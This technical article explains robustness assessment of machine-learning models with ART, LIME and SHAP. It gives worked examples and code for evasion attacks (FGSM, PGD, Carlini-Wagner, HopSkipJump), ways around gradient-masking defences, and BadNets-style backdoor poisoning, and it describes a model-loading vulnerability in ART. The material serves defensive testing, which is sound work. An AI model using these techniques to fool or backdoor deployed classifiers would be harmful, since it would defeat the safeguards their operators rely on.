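# The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, LIME and SHAP in AI security assessment

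## What the three tools are and what a security assessment asks

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), LIME and SHAP are open-source Python libraries for examining machine-learning models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from hand-written rules. ART attacks a model and measures how well it holds up. LIME and SHAP take a single output and estimate how much each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) contributed to it. A security assessor uses ART to find out whether an attacker can change an output and how much effort that takes, and uses LIME or SHAP to find out which inputs the output depended on.

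IBM Research released ART in 2018. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a library for researchers who benchmark new attacks and defences, and for developers who need to deploy secure systems. IBM gave ART to the Linux Foundation in 2020, hoping that AI and security specialists would build such tools together. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016, and Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017. LIME and SHAP came out of research on interpretability, which studies how people can make sense of a model's predictions, and neither was designed to model an attacker.

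### Why one answer does not supply the other

An attribution is the number that LIME or SHAP assigns to one feature for one output. The size of an attribution does not show whether the feature is a weak spot, as a toy spam filter can illustrate.

Suppose the filter computes a score of 3a − 4b, where a measures suspicious words and b measures words typical of ordinary mail, and blocks any message that scores above zero. A message with a = 1 and b = 0 scores 3, so the filter blocks it. SHAP compares each feature with reference inputs, called background data. If the only reference is an empty message (a = 0, b = 0), SHAP attributes all 3 points to a and none to b. However, the spammer can evade the filter with a smaller change to b than to a. Adding ordinary words until b reaches 0.75 lowers the score to zero, while removing suspicious words does so only once a has fallen by 1.

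If the blocking threshold is lowered from 0 to −20, the score is calculated the same way, so the attributions remain 3 and 0. But the spammer now has to push b to 5.75, more than seven times as far as before.

The reverse inference also fails. An attack that succeeds by raising b shows a way past the filter, but it does not show that the filter blocked the original message because of b. Relative to the empty message, b was not the reason. LIME, which fits a simple model to the behaviour around one input, would probably pick up the slope of b in a case this easy. But real models are nonlinear, and LIME summarises their behaviour over many sampled points, while an attacker needs only one point where the model fails.

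### The four threats

IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, the announcement of version 1.4, groups the attacks in the library under four threats: evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model without changing the model itself. The changed input is called an adversarial example. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular output and untargeted if any wrong output will do. In a well-known demonstration, black and white stickers on a road sign caused a vision model to misread the sign.

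Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or alters training data to degrade the model overall or to make it fail on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is a poisoning attack that makes the model fail when an input contains a trigger. In BadNets, which Gu and colleagues proposed in 2017, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The classifier learns to assign that class to any image with the patch. It behaves normally on images without the patch, so an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the backdoor.

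Extraction means copying a model's behaviour by querying it. The usual target is a model that a company offers over the internet while keeping its parameters secret. Attackers often want a good copy so that they can study its internals and prepare stronger attacks on the original.

An inference attack is an attempt to learn about a model's training data. Attackers use membership inference to find out whether a given record was in the training set, which is already a breach of privacy if the set consists of patients with a rare disease. In attribute inference, the attacker knows that a record is in the set and infers a missing value, such as the person's age or salary. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs typical training examples. IBM Research illustrates this with ten blurry digits recovered from a handwriting model, which is harmless, but the same attack would do harm if the model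 were trained on faces.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), instead sorts attacks by what the attacker violates: the availability of a service, the integrity of its outputs, or privacy. It groups extraction and membership inference under privacy and splits poisoning between availability and integrity. It also includes energy-latency attacks, which interfere with other users' timely access to a model and require only the ability to query it. These attacks don't clearly fit under any of IBM's four headings, so an assessment that works through all four threats does not cover every attack in NIST's taxonomy.

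### What the attacker knows and may change

Assessors must decide what counts as effort before they can judge how much effort an attack takes. They do this in a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows, can query and can change. Vassilev and colleagues list control over training data, labels, test inputs, source code and the model itself as separate capabilities, along with query access. Some attacks need several of these. A backdoor attack normally requires control of the training data to plant the trigger, and then of the test input to display it.

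An attacker's knowledge matters as much as their control. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, the derivatives that show how the model's error changes with each input feature, then use them to alter the input towards a wrong output. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more broadly, for full knowledge that includes the training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only outputs, which may include confidence scores or just the final label. The attacker can use many queries to estimate gradients, or search along the boundary between two classes. They can also train a similar model, called a surrogate, attack it with full access, and try the resulting adversarial examples on the real target, where they often work too. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues, so withholding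 the parameters gives little protection. In grey-box settings, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

Few outside attackers have white-box access. Assessors test under it anyway, because they want to know how the model fares against the worst case.

For evasion the main currency is the size of the change. Nicolae and colleagues write C(x) for the class that the model assigns to an input x. An untargeted attack looks for a change ρ such that C(x + ρ) ≠ C(x), while keeping ρ small. The perturbation budget, epsilon, is the largest size that the test allows, and "size" can mean any of four things:

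- The l0 norm counts the features that changed.
- The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes.
- The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance.
- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single feature.

Take an image of 100 pixels with brightness values between 0 and 1, and two ways of altering it:

| Change | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
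|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel up by 0.3, another down by 0.4 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Every pixel up by 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The two changes are equally large when measured in l2. An l-infinity budget of 0.1 allows the faint change to every pixel but not the two-pixel change, while an l0 budget of 5 allows only the two-pixel change. An epsilon is therefore close to meaningless without its norm. It also needs its scale, since many programs store brightness from 0 to 255, where a change of 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale becomes about 13.

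Once the budget is fixed, the assessor can report robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a stated attack within that budget. If a model gets 950 of 1,000 images right, and still gets 400 of those 950 right after the attack, its accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 40%. The 40% applies only to that attack and budget, and a better attack could lower it.

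Norms suit images better than other data, because an image change with a small norm is usually one that people overlook. A change that is tiny in l2 can turn a network-traffic record into something no real network would produce, or reverse the meaning of a sentence. Real attackers also don't limit themselves to changes that are small in some norm. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system's image classifier had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation. Blurring a logo can be a large change in every norm in the table, so a model with excellent robust accuracy at a small epsilon might still misclassify the blurred image.

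### Who asks for such an assessment

The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, is probably the nearest thing to an official vocabulary for AI security assessment. It is voluntary, lacks the force of law, and does not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends too much on the application. Vassilev and colleagues do want every mitigation tested against strong adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed against the particular defence under test, because researchers have a history of testing defences against weak attackers and then seeing stronger ones break them. AI 100-2 mentions some software, such as the TensorFlow Privacy library and ML Privacy Meter for membership inference, but NIST states that these mentions do not imply endorsement.

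The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is binding law. In the wording on the European Commission's *Article 15* page in April 2026, before that summer's amendments to the Act, high-risk AI systems must achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

The article covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity rather than robustness, where a reader coming from ART would look for them. The paragraph on robustness concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests remedies such as backup plans. The next paragraph, on cybersecurity, calls for measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples, and confidentiality attacks or model flaws. It does not name extraction or membership inference, though "confidentiality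 attacks" presumably covers both. In the Act's terms, then, an ART evasion test is mainly evidence about cybersecurity.

The article prescribes no tool, norm, epsilon, list of attacks or minimum robust accuracy. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to declare a robustness figure, and it does not require attributions at all. The Commission is to "encourage" methods of measurement, working with metrology and benchmarking bodies. An assessor may well offer ART results as evidence of compliance, and they could be good evidence, but the wording makes them neither necessary nor sufficient. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions that they think had received little attention in earlier work.

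The duties also do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that providers would use to show compliance were late. The requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometrics. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the EU legislation in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, and companies should not count on a further extension.

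A system on the market before the date set for it comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. But providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

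## Connecting a model to ART and fixing the attacker's access

Before attacking a model with ART, an assessor has to wrap it in an estimator, the Python object through which every attack sends inputs to the model and collects results. The estimator determines how much of the model an attack can access, so the assessor has to define the threat model before choosing one.

Suppose an online marketplace uses a neural network to sort sellers' photos into ten categories, one of which is banned goods. A seller wants the network to put a photo of banned goods in another category. The seller can upload photos and see the chosen category, but not the network's parameters or its confidence, and the site blocks an account after 500 uploads. The threat model lets the seller change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. The assessor wraps a function that returns only the final category to imitate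 this seller, and wraps the network itself, including its gradients, to find the worst case. The two tests will probably give different robust accuracies, so a report that quotes one of them has to state what access the attacker had in that test.

### What each estimator exposes

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) builds its estimators by combining classes. According to its *art.estimators* page, a base class covers what every model needs, such as a predict method and the shape of one input. Other classes add gradients, the internal activations of a neural network, or the structure of decision trees. An attack runs only if the estimator has the methods the attack calls.

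| Method | What it returns | Examples of what uses it |
|---|---|---|
| `predict` | A score or a label for each input | Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump (labels are enough); ZOO (needs scores) |
| `loss_gradient` | How the model's error changes with each input feature | Fast Gradient Method, Projected Gradient Descent |
| `class_gradient` | How each class's output changes with each input feature | DeepFool, Jacobian Saliency Map Attack |
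| `get_trees` | The decision trees inside the model | Robustness verification for tree ensembles, which is not an attack |

A wrapped PyTorch network has the first three methods, so most of the library's attacks on classifiers can be run on it. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation recommends that the network return logits, the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities. Returning probabilities can make the gradients from `class_gradient` very small. When a network gives its answer a probability of 0.9999, the slope of that probability with respect to its own logit is 0.9999 × 0.0001, or about 0.0001. An attack that follows this slope has almost no gradient to use, while the logit still has an ordinary slope.

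A decision tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it can't guide an attack. For example, a tree that splits on "income above 30,000" gives the same output at 29,000 as at 29,001. ART's Decision Tree Attack instead reads the splits directly, using methods such as `get_threshold_at_node` from the wrapper for a single scikit-learn tree. Attacks that need only predictions also work on trees.

For a model behind a web interface, the assessor can use BlackBoxClassifier, which needs little more than a predict function, the input shape and the number of classes. The attacker sees whatever that function returns, so if it passes on confidence scores that the real service hides, the test gives the attacker too much information. BlackBoxClassifier has no setting for a query limit, so in the marketplace case the assessor would have to count calls inside the function and stop at 500. The assessor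 can also supply a table of recorded inputs and labels instead of the function. The table has no entry for an altered photo, so it can't be used for evasion attacks, but it could be used for attacks that need only the model's outputs on known records.

ART can also simulate an attacker who estimates gradients from queries. QueryEfficientGradientEstimationClassifier wraps a classifier, queries it with many noisy copies of the input, and estimates the gradient from the predictions. The assessor sets the number of noisy samples. With 100 samples per estimate, a ten-step attack needs at least 1,000 queries for a single photo, twice what the marketplace allows.

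### Input range, preprocessing and a first check

The `clip_values` setting holds the smallest and largest values that a feature may take. Nicolae and colleagues write an attack's output as clip(x + ρ, x_min, x_max), which sets any value outside that range to the nearest limit. The `preprocessing` setting holds two numbers or arrays. ART subtracts the first from the input and divides the result by the second before passing it to the model.

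This sketch wraps the marketplace's network in both ways. It assumes photos of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels and pixel values from 0 to 1.

```python
import numpy as np
import torch
from art.estimators.classification import BlackBoxClassifier, PyTorchClassifier

white_box = PyTorchClassifier(
    model=model,                       # returns logits
    loss=torch.nn.CrossEntropyLoss(),
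    input_shape=(3, 32, 32),
    nb_classes=10,
    clip_values=(0.0, 1.0),
    preprocessing=(0.5, 0.25),         # subtract 0.5, then divide by 0.25
)

black_box = BlackBoxClassifier(
    labels_only,                       # returns one-hot labels, no scores
    input_shape=(3, 32, 32),
    nb_classes=10,
    clip_values=(0.0, 1.0),
)

scores = white_box.predict(x_test)
print("clean accuracy:", np.mean(scores.argmax(axis=1) == y_test))
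print("largest gap:", np.abs(scores - original_scores).max())
```

The last lines compare the wrapped model's output with scores the assessor saved from running the original model on the same photos without ART. Clean accuracy should match, and so should the individual scores, apart from rounding. Comparing accuracy alone is not enough, because two models can both be 95% accurate and still be wrong about different photos.

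A mismatch often comes from normalising twice, because the network already contains a layer that does what `preprocessing` does. Another common cause is the order of the image dimensions. ART's PyTorch wrapper takes the colour channels first by default, and its Keras wrapper takes them last. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, makes scores vary from run to run if it is left on.

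For tabular data, `clip_values` can hold a separate minimum and maximum for each column, such as 0 and 120 for age. This keeps each value in range, but an attack may still produce an implausible record, such as one with an age of 34.7 or one that lists a six-year-old as retired.

### An epsilon on the wrong scale

Clean accuracy does not depend on epsilon, so the check above can pass even when the attack is badly set up. An assessor who wants the usual perturbation limit for images, 8/255, writes `eps=8/255`, or about 0.031. That is right for pixels from 0 to 1. If the pixels run from 0 to 255, the same setting allows a change of only 0.031 brightness levels instead of 8, so the limit tested is 255 times smaller than the one the assessor will report.

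Suppose, for example, that a linear model rejects a photo when its score is above zero, and that the absolute values of its weights add up to 20 for pixels on the 0-to-1 scale. An attacker who moves every pixel by epsilon in the worst direction lowers the score by 20 times epsilon. With the intended budget, the score falls by 0.63, so a photo that scored 0.5 is accepted. With the mistaken budget, it falls by only about 0.0025, and the assessor records the model as robust on that photo. Saving the altered photo as an ordinary 8-bit image file would also remove the mistaken-budget change, because the file stores whole brightness levels and the change is small enough to be rounded away.

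The opposite mistake, `eps=8` on pixels from 0 to 1, lets the attack replace the whole image. Robust accuracy then drops to around zero, which prompts someone to investigate. An `eps` that is 255 times too small is more dangerous because it produces high robust accuracy, which nobody has much reason to question.

It is easy to set `eps` on the wrong scale. A quick-start guide on Builder.io sets `clip_values=(0, 255)` and then runs the Fast Gradient Method with `eps=0.1`, which is a tenth of one brightness level if the data have that range. heart-library, a package that builds on ART, includes an example in *Source code for heart_library.estimators.classification.pytorch* with `clip_values=(0, 255)` and `preprocessing=(0.0, 255)`. The network in that example receives values from 0 to 1, but the attack works on pixels from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 on the network's scale corresponds to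 `eps=8`.

Normalised data cause a milder version of this problem. If the assessor subtracts 0.5 and divides by 0.25 before passing the photos to ART, the range becomes −2 to 2, and an epsilon of 8/255 on that scale is only 2/255 on the original. The assessor can catch all these cases with one line of code that divides the largest difference between an attacked photo and its original by the width of the input range, then compares the result with the intended 3.1%.

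### Defences that have no usable gradient

Many systems alter an input before it reaches the model, for example by compressing an image or reducing its number of brightness levels, to try to destroy an attacker's changes. A white-box attack must also compute its gradient through this step, but any rounding in it has a slope of zero almost everywhere.

According to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.preprocessor* page, ART uses Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to attack defences that have no usable gradient. The attack runs the real defence when it computes the model's output. When it computes the gradient, it replaces the defence with a differentiable function, by default the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. In effect, the attack takes the gradient at the defended input and applies it to the original.

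A defence that rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth turns both 0.63 and 0.64 into 0.6, so the true gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. If the model's error rises with brightness at 0.6, the identity approximation passes that gradient back through the defence, and the attack adds its full 0.031 to the 0.63 pixel, reaching 0.661. The defence rounds this to 0.7, so a change of 0.031 in the pixel changes the model's input by 0.1.

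The identity function approximates rounding and mild JPEG compression reasonably well because their output resembles the input. It works poorly for a defence that shifts or rebuilds the image, because the gradient for one pixel may then belong to another. In such cases, the assessor can override the method `estimate_gradient`. InverseGAN, an ART defence that replaces the input with a similar generated image, has its own version of this method. For defences that act at random, ART can average the gradient over many random transformations. An attack may still fail because the gradient approximation is poor, even if the model is vulnerable. This is a form of gradient masking.

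ART can account for a defence only if the assessor passes it to the estimator as `preprocessing_defences`. The assessor also checks two switches, `apply_fit` and `apply_predict`, which turn the defence on during training and prediction respectively. Both are on by default for JPEG compression but off for InverseGAN, so an assessor who adds InverseGAN without changing the defaults will attack an undefended model and may not notice.

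### Versions and coverage

ART's first release offered a handful of evasion attacks and defences, with ready-made networks for two standard image datasets, according to NewReleases' *ART 0.1.0*. Version 1.0 extended the library to conventional models and to tabular data, which IBM Research considered especially useful to companies. Version 1.20.0 added support for YOLO object detectors from version 8 onwards and removed TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, along with every tool and attack that existed only for those frameworks, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*.

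The hosted documentation for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) was still out of date in June 2026. Its front page listed TensorFlow 1 and MXNet as supported libraries, and its estimator pages described MXNet classes. The project description in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20* on PyPI, the Python package index, omits MXNet and is more reliable. A team with an old MXNet model can either install an older version of ART, convert the model to a supported framework and repeat the clean-accuracy check, or wrap the model as a black box and lose access to its gradients.

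In June 2026, the download tracker Pepy listed 1.20.1, released on 7 July 2025, as ART's latest version. That is a long gap for a project that has had 67 releases, about one every five weeks on average, according to releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. OpenTrain, a site that tracks research code, recorded a change to the repository in December 2025, so development had not stopped altogether. Anyone starting an assessment should check PyPI for a newer release and record the exact version used. Pepy attributes only 63% of a recent quarter's downloads to 1.20.1, so two people who both report "ART results" may well have run different code.

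The project claims support for "all data types", including images, tables, audio and video. Its estimator modules cover classification, regression, object detection, object tracking, speech recognition and generation, but its attacks cover these tasks much less evenly. Most of the evasion attacks in the documentation were developed for classifiers, usually image classifiers. There are a few for speech recognition, and those for object detection are mostly adversarial patches. Several attacks are implemented for only one framework, so the available tests can depend on whether the model uses PyTorch or TensorFlow.

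The documentation lists no estimator module for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to choose actions by trial and error. In a bug report on GitHub, a user worked around this by wrapping a policy network, the part that picks the next action, as an ordinary classifier with one class per action. The report was about the Brendel and Bethge attack, which failed because the user had given `clip_values` as arrays and the attack accepted only single numbers. Even when the code runs, this workaround shows only whether a changed observation leads to a different action at one moment, whereas an attacker usually cares about the whole episode. For example, a robot that turns left one step too early may recover or may fall down the stairs, but the classifier test counts one misclassification in either case.

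### Loading a supplied model

White-box testing usually requires opening a model file that somebody else made, and that file can be malicious. NIST's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw that exposes ART to such files in versions up to and including 1.20.1. The flaw is in ART's component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning pipelines on clusters of computers.

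The component opens model files with PyTorch's `torch.load` function without setting `weights_only=True`. PyTorch files use Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding objects, and those instructions can call other code. An attacker can upload a doctored file to the storage that the pipeline reads from, or change the `model_id` setting to point to one. When the pipeline loads the file to test the model's robustness, the attacker's code runs on the machine. *CVE-2026-31229*, a page on the flaw by the security company Averlon, lists its severity as 9.8 out of 10.

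NIST's entry lists no fixed version, and 1.20.1, the latest release as of June 2026, is affected. Users of the Kubeflow component should assume it is unsafe until a release note lists a fix. In the meantime, Halo Security, another security firm, advises blocking outside access to affected Kubeflow installations and disabling pipelines that load external models.

An assessor who calls ART from their own script doesn't use that component, but they face the same danger if they open a client's file carelessly. They should treat a supplied model as untrusted software, because even an honest client may have downloaded it from somewhere else. It is sensible to open it in a disposable machine or container with no passwords, no client data beyond the test set and no internet access. Setting `weights_only=True` blocks arbitrary pickled objects but doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights.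 If the client can't supply a file that loads this way, the assessor can leave the model on the client's server and query it through BlackBoxClassifier, but this rules out the white-box test.

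## Running evasion attacks and measuring robust accuracy

An evasion attack searches for changes to an input that make the model misclassify it, and a weak search succeeds on fewer inputs than a strong one. Robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attack produced it and how that attack works.

### One step along the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which ART lists as the Fast Gradient Method, is the simplest of these attacks. It takes the gradient of the model's loss, the error that training tries to reduce, and moves every feature by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, give the formula as

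x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

where J is the loss, y is the true class and ε is the budget.

Suppose a model computes the score 2a − b + 0.5c − 0.7 from three features and chooses class 1 when the score is positive. For the input (0.6, 0.2, 0.4), the score is 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. If class 1 is correct, the loss rises as the score falls, so FGSM lowers a and c by ε and raises b by ε. This lowers the score by 2ε + ε + 0.5ε = 3.5ε.

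| ε | Changed input | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.20, 0.40) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.10 | (0.50, 0.30, 0.30) | 0.15 | 1 |
| 0.15 | (0.45, 0.35, 0.25) | −0.025 | 0 |

The class flips once ε passes 0.5/3.5, or about 0.143. No other attack could flip it with a smaller l-infinity budget, because the slopes of a linear model are the same everywhere. A neural network's slopes change with the input, so one long step can miss a perturbation that would flip the class.

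### Many short steps

A model with one feature x might have the score 100(x − 0.04)² − 0.06. At x = 0 the score is 0.10, and it falls as x rises. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 jumps to x = 0.1, where the score is 0.30, so the input is further from being misclassified than before. A step of only 0.02 would have lowered the score to −0.02 and flipped the class.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) avoids this by taking short steps and computing the gradient again after each one:

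1. Start at the original input, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Move every feature by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the total change is now over the budget, pull it back to the nearest change that is allowed. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then restart from another random point and keep any input that fools the model.

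In the notation of Nicolae and colleagues, one round of the attack is x_new = x + project(x_old + α · sign(∇J(x_old, y)) − x, p, ε), where x is the original input and p is the norm. For the l-infinity norm, the projection limits each feature's change to at most ε in either direction, so with ε = 0.1 a change of (0.12, −0.03) becomes (0.10, −0.03). For l2, it scales the whole change down to length ε if it is longer than that, so with ε = 0.25 a change of (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, becomes (0.15, 0.20). An l2 attack also steps along the gradient itself instead of using only its signs.

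Restarts matter because a search can get stuck in a spot where every small move makes things worse for the attacker. ART runs PGD once, from the original input, unless the assessor sets `num_random_init`. This sketch attacks the marketplace's network from the previous section at four budgets:

```python
from art.attacks.evasion import ProjectedGradientDescent

correct = white_box.predict(x_test).argmax(axis=1) == y_test

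for eps in (2/255, 4/255, 8/255, 16/255):
    attack = ProjectedGradientDescent(
        white_box, norm=np.inf, eps=eps, eps_step=eps / 4,
        max_iter=40, num_random_init=5,
    )
    x_adv = attack.generate(x=x_test, y=y_test)
    survived = white_box.predict(x_adv).argmax(axis=1) == y_test
    print(eps, np.mean(correct & survived))
```

The last line counts a photo only if the model was right both before and after the attack. Without `correct`, a photo the model initially misclassified could count as robust if the attack happened to push it into the right class.

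### The smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD ask whether an attack can succeed within a given budget. Carlini and Wagner's attack instead looks for the smallest change that succeeds. Petrov and Hospedales write it as minimising the distance D(x, x + μ) subject to f(x + μ) ≤ 0, where

f(x′) = max(max{Z(x′)_i : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)_t, −k)

Here t is the attacker's target class, and Z contains the model's logits in the original attack. The function f reaches zero when the value for t equals the highest value among the other classes. If k is above zero, the attack continues until the value for t exceeds that highest value by k.

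Because the constraint is hard to handle directly, the attack minimises D + c · f and searches for a good value of c. If c is too small, the attack changes the input too little to flip the class, and if c is too large, it changes the input more than necessary.

The smallest l2 change that brings the three-feature model's score to exactly zero can be calculated by hand. It lowers a by 0.190, raises b by 0.095 and lowers c by 0.048. Its l2 length is 0.218, compared with 0.247 for the smallest FGSM change that does the same. But changing a by 0.190 exceeds an l-infinity budget of 0.15, while FGSM can flip the class within that budget. An assessor with an l-infinity budget who ran only the l2 attack could therefore find the result over budget and wrongly record this input as robust. ART has separate l0, l2 and l-infinity versions of the attack.

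Carlini and Wagner's attack became known for breaking defensive distillation, succeeding every time against a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The attack stops right at the boundary, so rounding when the image is saved can undo it. Setting k above zero leaves a margin for the rounding.

### Four attacks in one

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an input as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the ordinary training loss, and the other uses a ratio of differences between logits, whose gradient doesn't vanish when the model is very confident. The third attack, FAB, looks for a minimal change that alters the model's prediction, and the fourth, Square, uses no gradients. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy models lose when they are made robust, researchers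 widely accept AutoAttack as a strong evaluation that needs no parameter tuning. This makes it harder for poor settings to inflate the robustness score, though implementations differ between libraries.

Suppose the marketplace's network classifies 950 of 1,000 photos correctly. The first attack fools it on 450 of them, the second on 30 of the remaining 500, the third on 8 more and the fourth on 2. That leaves 460 correctly classified, a robust accuracy of 46%. Averaging the four attacks' success rates would make the network look more robust, but a real attacker can try all four on the same photo and needs only one to work.

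### Attacks that only query the model

An attacker without access to gradients can still search for adversarial examples by trial and error. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, divides those that query the target into score-based attacks, which need the model's confidence in each class, and decision-based attacks, which need only the final label.

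Square is a score-based attack that tries to shrink the margin between the correct class and its nearest rival. It picks a square patch at a random position, changes the pixels in it by the full budget, and queries the model. If the patch moves the correct class from 0.70 to 0.62 and its rival from 0.20 to 0.27, the margin drops from 0.50 to 0.35 and the attack keeps the patch. Otherwise it discards the patch and tries another. Each try uses one query. ART's default is 100 tries per photo, while the standard version of AutoAttack allows 5,000.

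HopSkipJump is decision-based, and it works from the other side of the boundary:

1. It starts from an image that the model already puts in the wrong class, such as a photo of something else.
2. It moves that image towards the original by repeated halving, until it sits just on the wrong side of the boundary.
3. It queries many slightly nudged copies and uses their labels to estimate which direction leads away from the correct class.
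4. It takes a step in that direction, moves back towards the original, and repeats.

With ART's default settings, step 3 takes roughly 24,000 queries for one photo, because it runs for 50 rounds and round t uses about 100√t nudged copies. The marketplace's seller, who sees only the category and loses the account after 500 uploads, could finish three rounds (100 + 141 + 173 = 414) and would reach the limit during the fourth. HopSkipJump takes no epsilon. It returns the closest adversarial example it has found, so the assessor has to check whether that example is within the budget.

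Zheng and colleagues found that inputs far from the decision boundary take more queries to attack, so an attack with a tight query limit succeeds mostly on inputs close to the boundary.

A seller with few uploads could instead train a surrogate, run PGD on it, and upload only the finished photo. This table matches the attacks to the attacker's access:

| What the attacker has | Suitable attack | Cost per input |
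|---|---|---|
| Gradients, for a quick first check | FGSM | One gradient |
| Gradients and a fixed budget | PGD with restarts, then AutoAttack | Hundreds or thousands of model runs |
| Gradients, when the question is how small a change can be | Carlini and Wagner | A long optimisation |
| Confidence scores | Square | One query per try |
| Final labels only | HopSkipJump | About 24,000 queries at ART's defaults |
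| Almost no queries | PGD on a surrogate | One query for each finished attempt |

### Reporting several budgets

Testing at a single budget can miss a collapse at a slightly larger one. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) reports attacks on four detectors of malicious network traffic at four budgets. Each input was a flow, a row of numbers that summarises one connection. A budget of 0.2 let the attacker roughly double a typical feature, and 0.5 let them multiply it by about five. The table shows the share of malicious flows that one detector, a small convolutional network, still caught when its threshold was set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless traffic.

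| Attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise of the same size | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 96.7% |
| PGD on a surrogate | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 75.8% |
| PGD on the detector itself | 99.8% | 99.7% | 97.0% | 22.0% |
| SimBA (score-based) | 99.7% | 99.3% | 90.9% | 18.7% |

Testing only up to 0.1 would have made this detector look almost fully robust, and about as robust as a second neural network in the study, a transformer that scored 99.4% under SimBA at 0.1. The two differed at 0.5, where the transformer still scored 66.7%. The noise row shows that the damage comes from the direction of the change rather than its size. SimBA, which raises or lowers one feature at a time and keeps changes that reduce the detector's score, did slightly better than white-box PGD, although Zaro ran it on a smaller sample of flows. SimBA did this with less access to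 the detector, so the ten-step PGD was probably not the strongest white-box attack available.

Some studies report no perturbation budget. Maarouf, Sattar and Matrawy (2021), in *Evaluating Resilience of Encrypted Traffic Classification against Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, ran ART's ZOO, PGD and DeepFool on classifiers of encrypted traffic and found that DeepFool did the most damage. The paper gives neither an epsilon nor a measured distance, so a reader can't tell whether DeepFool searched more effectively or just changed the inputs more. Attacks can differ greatly in how much they change an input. On one image that Petrov and Hospedales tested, the first adversarial example from a crude noise attack was over 4,000 times as far from the original as DeepFool's, measured by mean squared error.

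### How precise the figure is

Robust accuracy measured on a sample has a sampling error. For a proportion p measured on n inputs, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If the model still classifies 460 of 1,000 photos correctly, its robust accuracy is 46%, plus or minus about 3 points. At the same accuracy, the margin would be nearly 10 points with 100 photos and about 1 point with 10,000.

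The margin accounts for chance in which photos were in the test set, but not for the possibility that a stronger attack exists. If a stronger attack fooled the model on 60 of the 460 remaining photos, robust accuracy would drop to 40%, below the interval of 43% to 49%. Using more test photos would only narrow the interval around 46%. The accurate wording is therefore "46% under this attack at this budget", and the worst-case figure for those photos is at most 46%.

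The margin of error doesn't account for variation from retraining either. Zaro trained the convolutional network five times with different random seeds, and its detection rate under SimBA at ε = 0.5 ranged from 7.1% to 31.5%, while the sampling error on that many flows is under 2 percentage points. Testing one trained copy therefore measures only that copy's robustness, and the client may well replace it soon after the assessment.

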